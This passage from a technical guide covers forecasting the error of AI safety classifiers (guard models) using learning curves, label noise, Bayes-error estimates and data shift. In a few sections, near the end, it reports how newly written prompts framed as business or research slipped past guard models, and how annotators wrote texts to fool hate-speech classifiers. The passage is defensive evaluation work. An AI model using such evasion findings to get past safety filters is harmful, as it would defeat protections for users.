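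That is a reason to qualify the earlier advice to keep whichever design is ahead on the pilot data. Kielhöfer's tests supported that advice, but they covered noisy curves for tabular data and stopped at a few thousand examples. Following it is riskier when the designs use very different pretrained models and the planned dataset is hundreds of times larger than the pilot.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report larger errors in *LENSLLM*, where they used the rectified law to predict losses. Across 14 models and three datasets, the law's typical error was between 0.087 and 0.150. Replacing D_l with a quantity calculated from how the network responds to training cut the error to between 0.017 and 0.036. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.007 above, which measures how well a curve fits on a logarithmic scale.

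Neither study used safety tasks, and both measured the loss on text that the models generated. A safety classifier often only has to output one of two labels, so its early phase could be much shorter or have a different cause. A team can check for such a phase by seeing whether its own classifier's loss falls by more with each successive doubling.

### Comparing guard models with different training sets

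Developers often call a safety classifier for a language model a guard model, and many publish both the model and the size of its training set. Different guard models may not fall on a single learning curve, however. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them in *TRACE* on the same English and Chinese material, which included users' prompts and the reasoning that language models wrote before answering. The table gives F1 scores for several of the guards.

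| Guard model | Parameters | Training examples | F1 on prompts | F1 on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 10,500 | 60.5 | 59.0 |
| LlamaGuard-1 | 7 billion | 13,997 | 39.9 | 24.3 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86,759 | 86.4 | 59.6 |
| Octopus | 14 billion | 200,000 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| NemotronGuard | 8 billion | 514,617 | 86.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 75.7 |
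| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 1.91 million | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 1.91 million | 91.2 | 82.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 84.3 |

Prompt scores rise steeply and then flatten after about 87,000 examples, but factors other than the amount of training data may contribute to this pattern. The lowest-scoring guards are also among the oldest, and they use older base models and different definitions of harm. The two PolyGuard models had the same training data, yet the larger one scored 7.6 points higher on prompts and 16.7 points higher on reasoning. Those differences are larger than many of the gaps between guards trained on very different amounts of data.

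The counts don't measure the same thing either. PolyGuard's examples cover 17 languages, about 112,000 per language if split evenly, but the test uses only two languages. Octopus was trained on S-Eval, which also supplied the test's unsafe prompts, so it may have seen some of them before.

Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard make a fairer comparison because their largest versions share a base model, Qwen3-8B. YuFeng-XGuard had more than twice as much training data. It scored 8.5 points higher on reasoning and 2.5 points higher on final answers, but slightly lower on prompts. Wu and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than causal because data quality, labelling and training details may also differ.

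Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters on WildGuard's training data, adding machine-written labels for the type of harm and the method of attack. The model averaged 87.7 on five sets of prompts, close to the 88.0 averaged by WildGuard, which is 23 times larger. PolyGuard, trained on about 22 times as many examples as WildGuard, averaged 89.4. Its 1.4-point lead over WildGuard may come from the additional data, the different base model or both.

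To isolate the effect of the amount of data, someone would have to train one base model on random subsets of different sizes from a single classifier's training set. WildGuard's training set would be large enough for five sizes, from about 5,400 examples to all 86,759.

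## What the fitted limit consists of

A fitted floor of 5% suggests that a classifier's measured error will level off near 5%, but it doesn't show where the remaining errors come from. Some may occur on inputs that nobody could label with certainty. Others may come from mistakes in the test labels, or from weaknesses in the classifier that a different design or training method would fix.

### The parts of the floor

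Viering and Loog use the term "hypothesis class" for all the models that a training procedure could return, such as every possible straight-line boundary between two classes. If the test labels are correct, the floor has three parts:

floor = Bayes error + (lowest error in the class − Bayes error) + (error that training approaches − lowest error in the class)

The Bayes error comes from inputs that don't determine their label, so it can shrink if the classifier is given more information, such as the conversation before the latest question. The next term is large if the model is too simple or its features leave out relevant information. The last term is large if the training method fails to find the best model in the class even with unlimited data.

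In Peterson's problem, the nearest-neighbour rule's error approaches 33.3%, of which 25 points are Bayes error. The rule would make the best possible decisions if it stored only one harmless example at 0.25 and one harmful example at 0.75, so the other 8.3 points come from the training procedure, which stores every example it receives.

More data of the same kind can't lower the floor, but other changes can.

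| Source of error | Better labels | Clearer policy | Stronger base model or training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input doesn't determine the label | No | Only where the rules were unclear | Only if the model also sees more context |
| Random mistakes in the test labels | Yes | Somewhat, if raters then make fewer mistakes | No |
| Systematic mistakes in the labels | Yes | Yes, if raters misread the rules | No |
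| Limits of the model, features or training | No | Sometimes, if the new rules are easier to learn | Yes |

Meta's moderation study shows how a training method can impose a limit. When Liu and colleagues rewarded their model only for the right verdict, it soon stopped improving. The reasoning it wrote before answering "true" or "false" shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. They got better results by also rewarding the quality of the reasoning. The study measured this plateau over training steps rather than dataset sizes, but a learning curve built from such runs would level off too early for the same reason.

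### Random errors in the test labels

Suppose each test label is wrong with probability η, whatever the input and whatever the classifier's answer. Let e be the classifier's true error. The test counts an answer as wrong in two cases. Either the answer is wrong and the label is right, with probability e(1 − η), or the answer is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − e)η. Adding the two gives

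measured error = η + (1 − 2η)·e

If 5% of labels are wrong and the classifier is wrong 2% of the time, the measured error is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 6.8%. Even a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong 5% of the time.

Substituting the power law with offset for e changes the floor to η + (1 − 2η)a and the coefficient to (1 − 2η)b. The exponent stays the same, so the shape of the curve does not show that the labels are noisy.

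A team that knows η can recover the true floor by subtracting η from the measured floor and dividing by 1 − 2η. If the measured floor is 5% and 3% of test labels are wrong, the true floor is 0.02/0.94, or 2.1%. If 4% are wrong, it is 1.1%. A one-point mistake in η shifts the result by about a point, so the team should estimate η by having experts recheck a random sample of test items.

Random errors in the training labels do less lasting harm. The formula applies to every model in the hypothesis class, and 1 − 2η is positive when fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the model with the lowest error on noisy labels also has the lowest error on correct labels. With enough data, a good training procedure can find that model. This is the best case, and large networks may fall short of it in practice because they can memorize wrong labels.

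When harmful inputs are rare, even a little label noise can make measured recall very inaccurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test items are harmful and 1% of all labels are wrong. About 99 harmless items and 99 harmful ones would then be labelled harmful. A perfect classifier would flag only half of these items, so its measured recall would be 50%.

### Errors that a classifier can learn

Systematic errors are worse because a classifier can learn them. Suppose a policy allows people to quote slurs when they report abuse, but the raters label every such report as harmful. If these reports make up 4% of posts, a classifier that learns the raters' mistake will get all of them wrong but be scored as correct, because the test labels contain the same mistake. As it trains on more examples, its measured error falls while its true error rises. The fitted floor falls too, and more labels from the same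 raters won't reveal the problem.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies, but some consistently marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely.

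Such habits can be easy to predict. Oesterling and colleagues also fitted short lists of rules, based on which topics a text mentions, to the safety labels from five language models. The rules matched 71–83% of each model's labels on new texts. A large classifier could presumably learn a rater's habits at least as well.

Published safety benchmarks appear to contain many labelling errors, mostly safe prompts labelled as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an open guard model, reviewed 1,420 cases in which the model disagreed with the benchmark labels. It attributed 51.5% to labelling mistakes and 45.6% to real model errors, and the rest were unclear. Labelling mistakes accounted for 77% of apparent misses but only 3% of apparent false alarms. For example, the benchmarks had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. Correcting the labels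 cut the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

These corrections probably make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The reviewers applied the same written policy that the developers had used to generate the training data. They also checked only disagreements, so any item that both the benchmark and the classifier got wrong still counts as correct. Even so, label errors seem to have mattered more than model size. Correcting the labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3, while a model five times larger reached only 92.1 on the original labels.

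The problem also occurs outside safety. On the image benchmarks in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), roughly a third to a half of the most accurate models' errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

Label errors also tend to cluster in difficult inputs. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected new human labels for 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. They chose prompts that a trained classifier had given a 35–65% probability of being harmful. The new labels matched the old ones on only 72% of prompts, and most of the disagreement was about adversarial prompts. Because these prompts were chosen to be hard, 28% would be far too high an error rate for the whole dataset. But a single η for all inputs would understate the noise in the disguised requests that a safety classifier most needs to catch.

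### Scoring a classifier against individual raters

The discussion so far has assumed that each input has one correct label. But careful people who have read the same rules often disagree about whether a text is toxic or hate speech, and researchers usually take the majority's answer as the truth.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measures how much disagreement this hides. It compares a classifier with each person's stable opinion, meaning the label that person would give most often if asked many times. To remove slips and passing changes of mind, it uses cases in which the same person unknowingly labelled the same item twice.

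If a rater departs from their stable opinion with probability f each time, two of their labels will differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments with 4 to 10 raters each, and about 100,000 repeated labels. When people relabeled comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, they contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so f is about 18%. Applied in reverse, with f in place of η, the label-noise formula gives the share of people whose stable opinion is that a comment is toxic. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, that share is about 65%.

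Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's label. It would get a perfect score by the usual method. The table shows its scores against individual people's labels, both as given and with the slips removed.

| Task | Measure | Labels as given | Stable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Area under the ROC curve | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Toxic comments | Recall | 0.41 | 0.49 |
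| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

A real toxicity classifier scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against stable opinions, which is almost the same as the imaginary classifier's score. A team could therefore spend years raising the first score to 1 without noticeably increasing the number of people who agree with its classifier.

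The exact figures are less certain. When Gordon and colleagues estimated the slips from patterns across raters instead of repeated labels, the toxicity score rose from 0.73 to 0.81. They also checked the method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times. The correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between ordinary labels and those people's most frequent answers.

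They describe the imaginary classifier's scores as the best any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments. A classifier that output the share of people who find each comment toxic would rank comments better than one that gave only the majority's verdict.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found a similar gap. When Jigsaw's Perspective classifier rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only half the participants agreed.

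### Noise or a real difference in judgement

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise to remove. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, two trained reviewers checked every item and a third settled their disagreements. The review changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but 165 of the more detailed labels for the type of risk, failure or harm. This suggests that a clear question and trained reviewers can leave little disagreement. On this view, the accuracy ceiling is a classifier's best possible agreement with the settled labels.

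Others argue that a majority vote discards real differences in judgement. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had 637 people from 30 demographic groups judge 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. Agreement was low, with a reliability of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it would probably be higher on ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about. Women tended to rate the images as more harmful to themselves than men did, and Black raters more than White raters, but the differences were modest. A woman's score was higher than a man's with probability 0.55, and a Black rater's was higher than a White rater's with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

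Both views describe part of the data. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements. They had first given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators accepted the other person's reading as reasonable.

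Oesterling and colleagues argue that raters may disagree because they misunderstand the task, because the policy is ambiguous, or because they hold different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings, and clearer wording helps with ambiguity. For example, the rules for the DICES dataset didn't say whether a chatbot that changes the subject has responded safely enough. Differences in values require someone to decide whose judgement counts. Ambiguity and differences in values can be hard to separate, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

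That decision also determines what the accuracy ceiling means. At Meta, policy staff set the standard, so a team there can reasonably ask how closely a classifier could match their labels. No comparable authority decides which comments people find offensive, so a filter that hides such comments could be nearly perfect for one group of users and poor for another. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* proposes setting thresholds for individuals or groups. *Jury Learning* (2022) instead models each annotator separately, so that developers can choose openly whose views a classifier should follow.

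The ceiling can also differ between two reasonable sets of labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares the labels used to train its safety classifiers with the human labels for the same items. A classifier that matched the training labels perfectly would be 92% accurate against the human labels on one dataset and 93% on another.

A classifier's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree. If two raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on only 82% of items, but a classifier could still be right on every item. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a majority vote among several language models on harmful election posts surpassed the agreement between human annotators.

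### Estimating the best possible error directly

A team can estimate the Bayes error without training a classifier. Let p be the probability that an input's label is "harmful", given everything the classifier can see. The best decision is to choose the likelier label, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, therefore average this quantity over a sample of inputs:

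estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σ min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

The calculation uses only the probability that each input is labelled "harmful". This could be estimated by asking many people to label the input and taking the share who say "harmful". The estimate is valid if the inputs are a random sample of those the classifier will face, and if the raters see the same information and follow the same standard as whoever labelled the test set.

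Suppose 99% of raters would agree on the label for 800 of a team's 1,000 inputs, 90% for another 150, and 60% for the remaining 50. The table shows the lowest possible error against one rater's label, the average estimate of that error from asking three raters about each input, and the lowest possible error against a majority vote of five raters.

| Inputs | Raters who would agree | Best error against one rater | Estimate from three raters | Best error against a majority of five |
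|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 99% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 90% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 60% | 40.0% | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| All 1,000 | | 4.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The 50 most disputed inputs contribute almost half of the 4.3%. They also cause most of the shortfall in the estimate from three raters, because three raters will sometimes all agree on a disputed input by chance. With one rater per input, the estimate is always zero.

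*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that having few raters can make the estimate of the optimal error too low on average, but not too high. The shortfall shrinks quickly as raters are added, except on inputs where opinion is almost evenly split. For a set of 10,000 photographs with about 50 labels each, the paper lowers the limit on the estimate's error from the earlier theory's 56 percentage points to 0.28.

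A mismatch between raters and test labels can make the estimate of the best possible error too high. In that photograph set, the raters saw shrunken images, while the original labels came from full-sized ones. The raters were therefore less certain, and the estimate was higher than the 0.05% error that an existing classifier had achieved.

Ushio and colleagues correct such distorted probabilities by comparing them with one ordinary label per input. Their preferred method, isotonic calibration, sorts the inputs by the raters' probabilities and finds the rising sequence of new probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels. With enough inputs, this gives the right answer even if the raters' probabilities are too high or too low, as long as those probabilities rank the inputs correctly.

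A well-calibrated classifier can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Calibration means that, of all inputs given a probability of 30%, about 30% are harmful. Averaging min(p, 1 − p) over a calibrated classifier's scores gives that classifier's own error rate at a threshold of 0.5. For example, if half of all inputs are harmful, a classifier that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, and the formula gives a Bayes error of 50% even if the task is easy. A team therefore can't use its classifier's confidence to find out how much better another classifier could be.

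### Comparing the estimate with the fitted floor

The fitted floor and the best possible error are comparable only if they refer to the same inputs and the same kind of label. In the running example, the fitted floor is 5%. If each test label came from one rater, the best possible error in the table above is 4.3%, so a better model or training method could lower the floor by at most 0.7 points. If each test label is a majority vote of five, the best possible error is 1.7% and the gap is 3.3 points. A gap that large would be a reason to try a stronger base model or look for systematic differences between the training and test labels.

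Either gap could easily be an artefact of the fit, since curves with floors anywhere from 0% to 7% pass close to the same four measured errors. A safer comparison uses the 8.2% error measured at the largest anchor, 4,000 examples. When the classifier is scored against single-rater labels, more data and better models together could remove at most 3.9 points of that error.

If the direct estimate is higher than the fitted floor, the fitted floor may be too low. If the direct estimate is higher than an error rate the classifier has already achieved, by more than the noise in both numbers, the two numbers must measure different things. The raters may have had less context than the people who labelled the test set, or the sample they rated may contain too many hard cases. Test items may also have leaked into the training data, in which case the measured learning curve is wrong as well.

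## When the data still to come differ from the data in hand

When a team extends a learning curve from 4,000 examples to 40,000, it assumes that the 4,000 are a random sample of the 40,000. Drawing the anchors at random from the pilot doesn't make this true, because later examples may come from a different distribution. A team often finishes labelling one category of harm before it starts the next. Then it looks for hard cases, adds examples written by a language model, and revises the policy when reviewers find gaps in it. After any of these steps, new examples differ from the earlier ones.

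### One category at a time

Suppose weapons requests make up 70% of harmful traffic and hacking requests the other 30%. The pilot contains only weapons requests, and the classifier misses 5% of them. It also misses 40% of hacking requests, but nobody has labelled any, so nobody knows. The true false negative rate is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 3.5% + 12% = 15.5%

The pilot's learning curve can look regular and pass every backtest even though the test set contains no hacking requests. A classifier that caught every weapons request would still miss 12% of harmful traffic, unless training on more weapons examples also helped it detect hacking requests. When the team adds hacking requests to the test set, the measured error will rise from 5% to 15.5%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

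The team can correct for this by measuring one curve per category, forecasting each one, and weighting the forecasts by expected traffic. If the forecasts for the full dataset are 4% for weapons and 12% for hacking, and hacking is expected to be 30% of harmful traffic, the overall forecast is 6.4%. The weights are uncertain too. If hacking turns out to be 40% of harmful traffic, the forecast rises to 7.2%. The team also needs some hacking examples to draw a hacking curve, so it should label a few hundred requests from every category early on.

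Separate curves for each category are much noisier. If 10% of a 4,000-example pilot is harmful, split evenly among ten categories, each category has 40 examples, and an anchor of 250 contains only two or three of them. With 1,000 harmful test items and a 5% error rate, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points overall but 2.2 points within each category of 100. Random noise partly cancels in the weighted average, but errors caused by the formula or by bounds on its parameters may not, since they can push every category's forecast in the same direction.

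*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) describes a system, mostly for images, that fits a learning curve to each "slice" of the data and uses the curves to decide how much to collect for each. Fitting curves for ten slices at ten training-set sizes, and updating them five times, would take 500 training runs. Tae and Whang cut this to about 50 by taking the same percentage of every slice, training one model on the mixture, and scoring it separately on each slice.

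This shortcut ignores the sometimes substantial effect of one slice on another. When Tae and Whang added only photographs of white men to a set of faces, the model's loss rose on most other groups but fell on white women. They therefore collect data in stages and refit the curves whenever the ratio between the largest and smallest slices has changed by more than a set amount. This worked better than fitting the curves once and spending the whole budget in one go.

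*Representation Matters* (2021) puts the dependence into the formula. With n_g examples from a group and n examples in total, the group's expected error is

e_g = a + b·n_g^(−α) + c·n^(−β)

The last term represents the benefit of examples from any group. But the formula has five parameters per group, and the paper fitted it to 1,240 measured points in one set of experiments. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tried it on other data and found that small changes to the set of included points greatly changed the estimates. Some groups gained nothing from a larger share of the data, so they had no trend to fit. A safety team with five anchors would do better to use simple curves and refit them often.

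Adding a category can also make a classifier worse at the ones it already handles. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested guard models on 32,460 human-labelled examples from 15 categories of harm. They found that the categories need different decision boundaries, which are hard to fit into one model, and proposed specialized guards instead. If a team expands a classifier from three categories to fifteen, the error curves for the first three may therefore shift upwards.

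A policy revision changes the correct labels, not the inputs. Suppose new wording reverses the correct label for 3% of inputs, and the classifier had learned to label all of them correctly under the old rule. Its error rises by 3 percentage points when the new policy takes effect. If the team relabels only the test set, the old training examples will produce an error floor 3 points too high. If it relabels nothing, the curve will still measure error under the old policy. The team has to relabel the affected items in both sets and rerun the anchors. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a reference set, labelled by subject experts, for judging moderation decisions while policies keep changing. Relabelling a set like this first takes little work and shows how many labels a revision affects.

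### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, developers use the current classifier to help choose which examples people label next, often picking those with the least certain predictions. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used active learning to find rare harmful content for its moderation classifier.

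Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, measured how much active learning can help. They hid the labels of 20,000 Wikipedia comments, 5% of which were abusive, and used a small language model to choose which labels to reveal, up to 2,000 in batches of 50. The resulting classifier reached an F1 of 0.855, compared with 0.807 for the same model trained on all 20,000. When half the comments were abusive, both methods scored 0.920. Much of the gain came from more balanced training data, since the model selected far more abusive comments than random draws did. The comparison slightly favours active learning, because Kirk and colleagues report the best score reached at any point in each run.

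In the simplest case, each selected label is worth k random ones, and the learning curve becomes

e(n) = a + b·(kn)^(−α)

The floor and exponent stay the same, but the curve reaches any given error with fewer labels. In the running example, 0.05 + 2·n^(−0.5), the error with 4,000 random examples is 8.2%. If k is 4, the error with 4,000 selected examples is 6.6%, the same as with 16,000 random ones.

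In practice k won't stay constant. The most useful examples may run out, in which case the error falls quickly at first and then more slowly than the early points suggest. If a team switches from random to selected examples halfway through, the curve will bend for reasons unrelated to the classifier's limits.

Selection also makes the anchors harder to measure. Suppose a classifier trained on 2,000 examples chose the next 2,000. A random subset of 500 from all 4,000 is then better than what the team could have collected with a budget of 500, because a classifier trained on 2,000 labels chose about half of it. As a result, the small anchors look too good and the curve looks too flat. To measure the true curve, the team has to replay the selection from the beginning at each budget, as Kirk and colleagues did by hiding labels they already had.

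The test set should remain a random sample, or the team should at least record how likely each item was to be picked. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs look risky. The team labels half of these and one in 200 of the rest, and finds 50 classifier errors among the 500 risky items and 5 among the other 495. The raw error rate is 55/995, or 5.5%. But each risky item stands for 2 inputs and each of the others for 200, so the estimated total is 50 × 2 + 5 × 200 = 1,100 errors, a rate of about 1.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses this principle to estimate how many views go to content that breaks the rules. The corrected estimate is unbiased but still noisy, because most of it comes from five errors, and there could easily have been three or eight.

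### A plateau that harder examples removed

A detector of AI-written text showed a misleading plateau. Like a safety classifier, it has to process huge numbers of ordinary documents with very few false alarms, although it does not flag harmful content. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes training the detector on larger and larger random samples. Performance levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each domain, such as news or reviews, or about 400,000 in total. Accuracy did not exceed 98% even with a million examples.

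Emi and Spero suspected that most examples were too easy. A network that already classifies a document correctly and confidently learns almost nothing from seeing another like it. They therefore changed how they chose the data:

1. Train on about 40,000 random examples per domain.
2. Run the detector on a pool of millions of documents known to be human-written, and collect those it wrongly calls AI-written. These are called hard negatives.
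3. For each one, have a language model write a "mirror" that matches its topic and length.
4. Add both to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the detector stops improving.

On human-written documents held out from this process, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. On emails, which were absent from the training data, it fell from 6.60% to 0.00%.

The company reported these figures itself and didn't give false negative rates before and after, so a stricter threshold could explain part of the fall. It probably doesn't explain most of it, since the finished detector was 99% accurate on a separate benchmark of 1,976 documents. That 99% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 98%, which came from a different test set.

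Someone who fitted a curve to the random samples would have estimated the accuracy ceiling at about 98%. That forecast may have been right for more random data, but the hard negatives changed the training distribution. A plateau under random sampling means that more random samples won't help much, but it is weak evidence about the gains possible from better-chosen examples.

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) provide some theory for this in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*. They analysed a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and is trained only on examples close to the boundary of some earlier classifier. They derived its test error when the number of examples and the number of input features grow together. Keeping the harder examples gives higher accuracy from the same number of examples, up to a point, after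 which stricter selection lowers accuracy. The benefit also depends on how closely the earlier classifier's boundary matches the true one.

They then tested the idea by generating images that an image classifier found uncertain. 400,000 such images gave the accuracy that otherwise took 3 million on a task with 100 classes, and 640,000 did better than 13 million on a task with 1,000 classes. Too much emphasis on uncertain images hurt accuracy here too, probably because some were harmful outliers. Which images were hard also changed during training, so a set of hard examples chosen once can go out of date.

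The theory assumes that every label is correct. In safety data, the hardest examples are often the ones that people label inconsistently, as Ferrao and colleagues found when they relabelled uncertain prompts. A team that selects these examples without checking their labels more carefully may add incorrect labels to its training data.

### Synthetic examples count for less

Synthetic examples may improve a classifier less than real ones, no matter how well they are chosen. In the 100-class image task, the best classifier trained on synthetic images reached 74.3% accuracy with 1.9 million images, while one trained on 130,000 real photographs reached 88.5%.

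*From Measurement Instruments to Data* (Birkenmaier, Roth and Sen, 2024) tested synthetic text by replacing human-labelled training examples with machine-written ones while keeping the total fixed. The table gives the F1 of the best version at each share of machine-written examples.

| Synthetic share | Sexism, same source | Sexism, four other datasets | Political topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
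| 30% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Birkenmaier and colleagues found that synthetic examples added nothing when they trained a classifier to detect sexism. Replacing 70% of the human labels with synthetic examples did not make the classifier worse, but it did as well or better when trained on only the remaining human labels. Synthetic examples did help for political topics, so their value depends on the task.

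One reason may be that all the synthetic texts in the sexism study were sexist. When the share of synthetic texts was high, the classifier could partly have learned to tell machine-written from human-written text. The texts also came from older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and newer ones may write better examples. Still, a team with 1,000 human labels and 9,000 synthetic ones can't use the human curve's value at n = 10,000 as its forecast. It should use the planned share of synthetic examples at every anchor and test on human-written inputs.

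The first row of the table shows that, with human labels only, F1 fell from 0.89 on the original source to 0.58 on other sexism datasets. That drop is far larger than the gap between the last anchor and the ceiling on most learning curves.

### Datasets built by fooling the classifier

Some teams pay people to find a classifier's mistakes before release. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech over four rounds of about 10,000 entries each. They trained a first model, M1, on 468,928 examples from 11 public datasets. Trained annotators then wrote texts to trick it, and the team added these to the training data for the next model. From the second round, half the entries were existing texts with small edits that reversed the correct label. The team also revised the annotation guidelines after every round, so nearly all the changes discussed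 in this section happened at once.

| Model | Entries that fooled it in its own round | F1 on round 1 test | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| M2 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| M3 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| M4 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The models clearly improved. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4, although some of the tricks suggested to annotators in round 2 resembled the weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

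The annotators were improving too, so the share of successful tricks is not a learning curve for the models. Vidgen and colleagues argue that it understates the models' progress for this reason. That may be true, but M4 was only about one point better than M3 on the round 4 test and one point worse on the round 3 test, so progress may have slowed.

A forecast made after round 1 would have been badly wrong. A model trained on that round's data alone scored 92.2 on the round 1 test, which left little room for improvement. It scored 47.7 on the round 3 test and 52.4 on the round 4 test.

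The number of examples was also a poor guide to accuracy. Adding the training data from the first three rounds, about 25,000 examples, increased the public data by only 5% but raised F1 on the round 4 test from 60.9 to 73.9. A model trained only on the roughly 8,000 examples from round 2 scored 74.9. Some of the public data's weakness probably came from labels that used different definitions of hate rather than from easy examples. Either way, no curve fitted to random subsets of the public data could have predicted these gains.

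In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues also found that performance was high when the same annotators had written the training and test entries, but dropped substantially when some annotators appeared only in the test set. They used held-out annotators in all later evaluations.

### Public benchmarks and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts, with drops ranging from about 6 percentage points (the paper gives both 6.3 and 6.5) to 57.2.

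The new set also has a smaller share of harmless prompts (7%, compared with about 38% of the public set), so a guard that flags almost nothing loses accuracy on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. The last two columns below estimate the share of harmful prompts each guard caught, based on Young's overall figures and assuming that each guard did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

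| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. The mix does not explain the falls for the three guards that did best on public data. When the prompts were new, these guards caught less than half, or only slightly more than half, as many harmful prompts as they did on public data.

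With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, which casts doubt on the smallest fall but not on the large ones. A more serious concern is that the study's author wrote the new prompts and expected their style to evade detection. Many present a request as ordinary business or research. One example is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many reviewers would consider harmless. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about policy.

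The guards' developers may also have trained on the public prompts. Young raises this possibility but says the results can't prove it, since the new prompts also differ in style and difficulty. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger gap for another detector, with an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes the gap to memorization, but a detector that catches nothing may have been built for a different kind of attack. JailbreakBench was also one of Young's public sources, so whether a benchmark is new depends on the classifier being tested.

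A team can check its own data for this problem by running its backtest in the order the data were collected, with each new batch as the hidden data. If the classifier's error is 8% on a random split but 20% on each new batch, 20% is the better estimate of its error on the next batch. This check covers only the kinds of change that occurred during collection, and inputs may change in other ways after deployment.

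## When inputs drift over time

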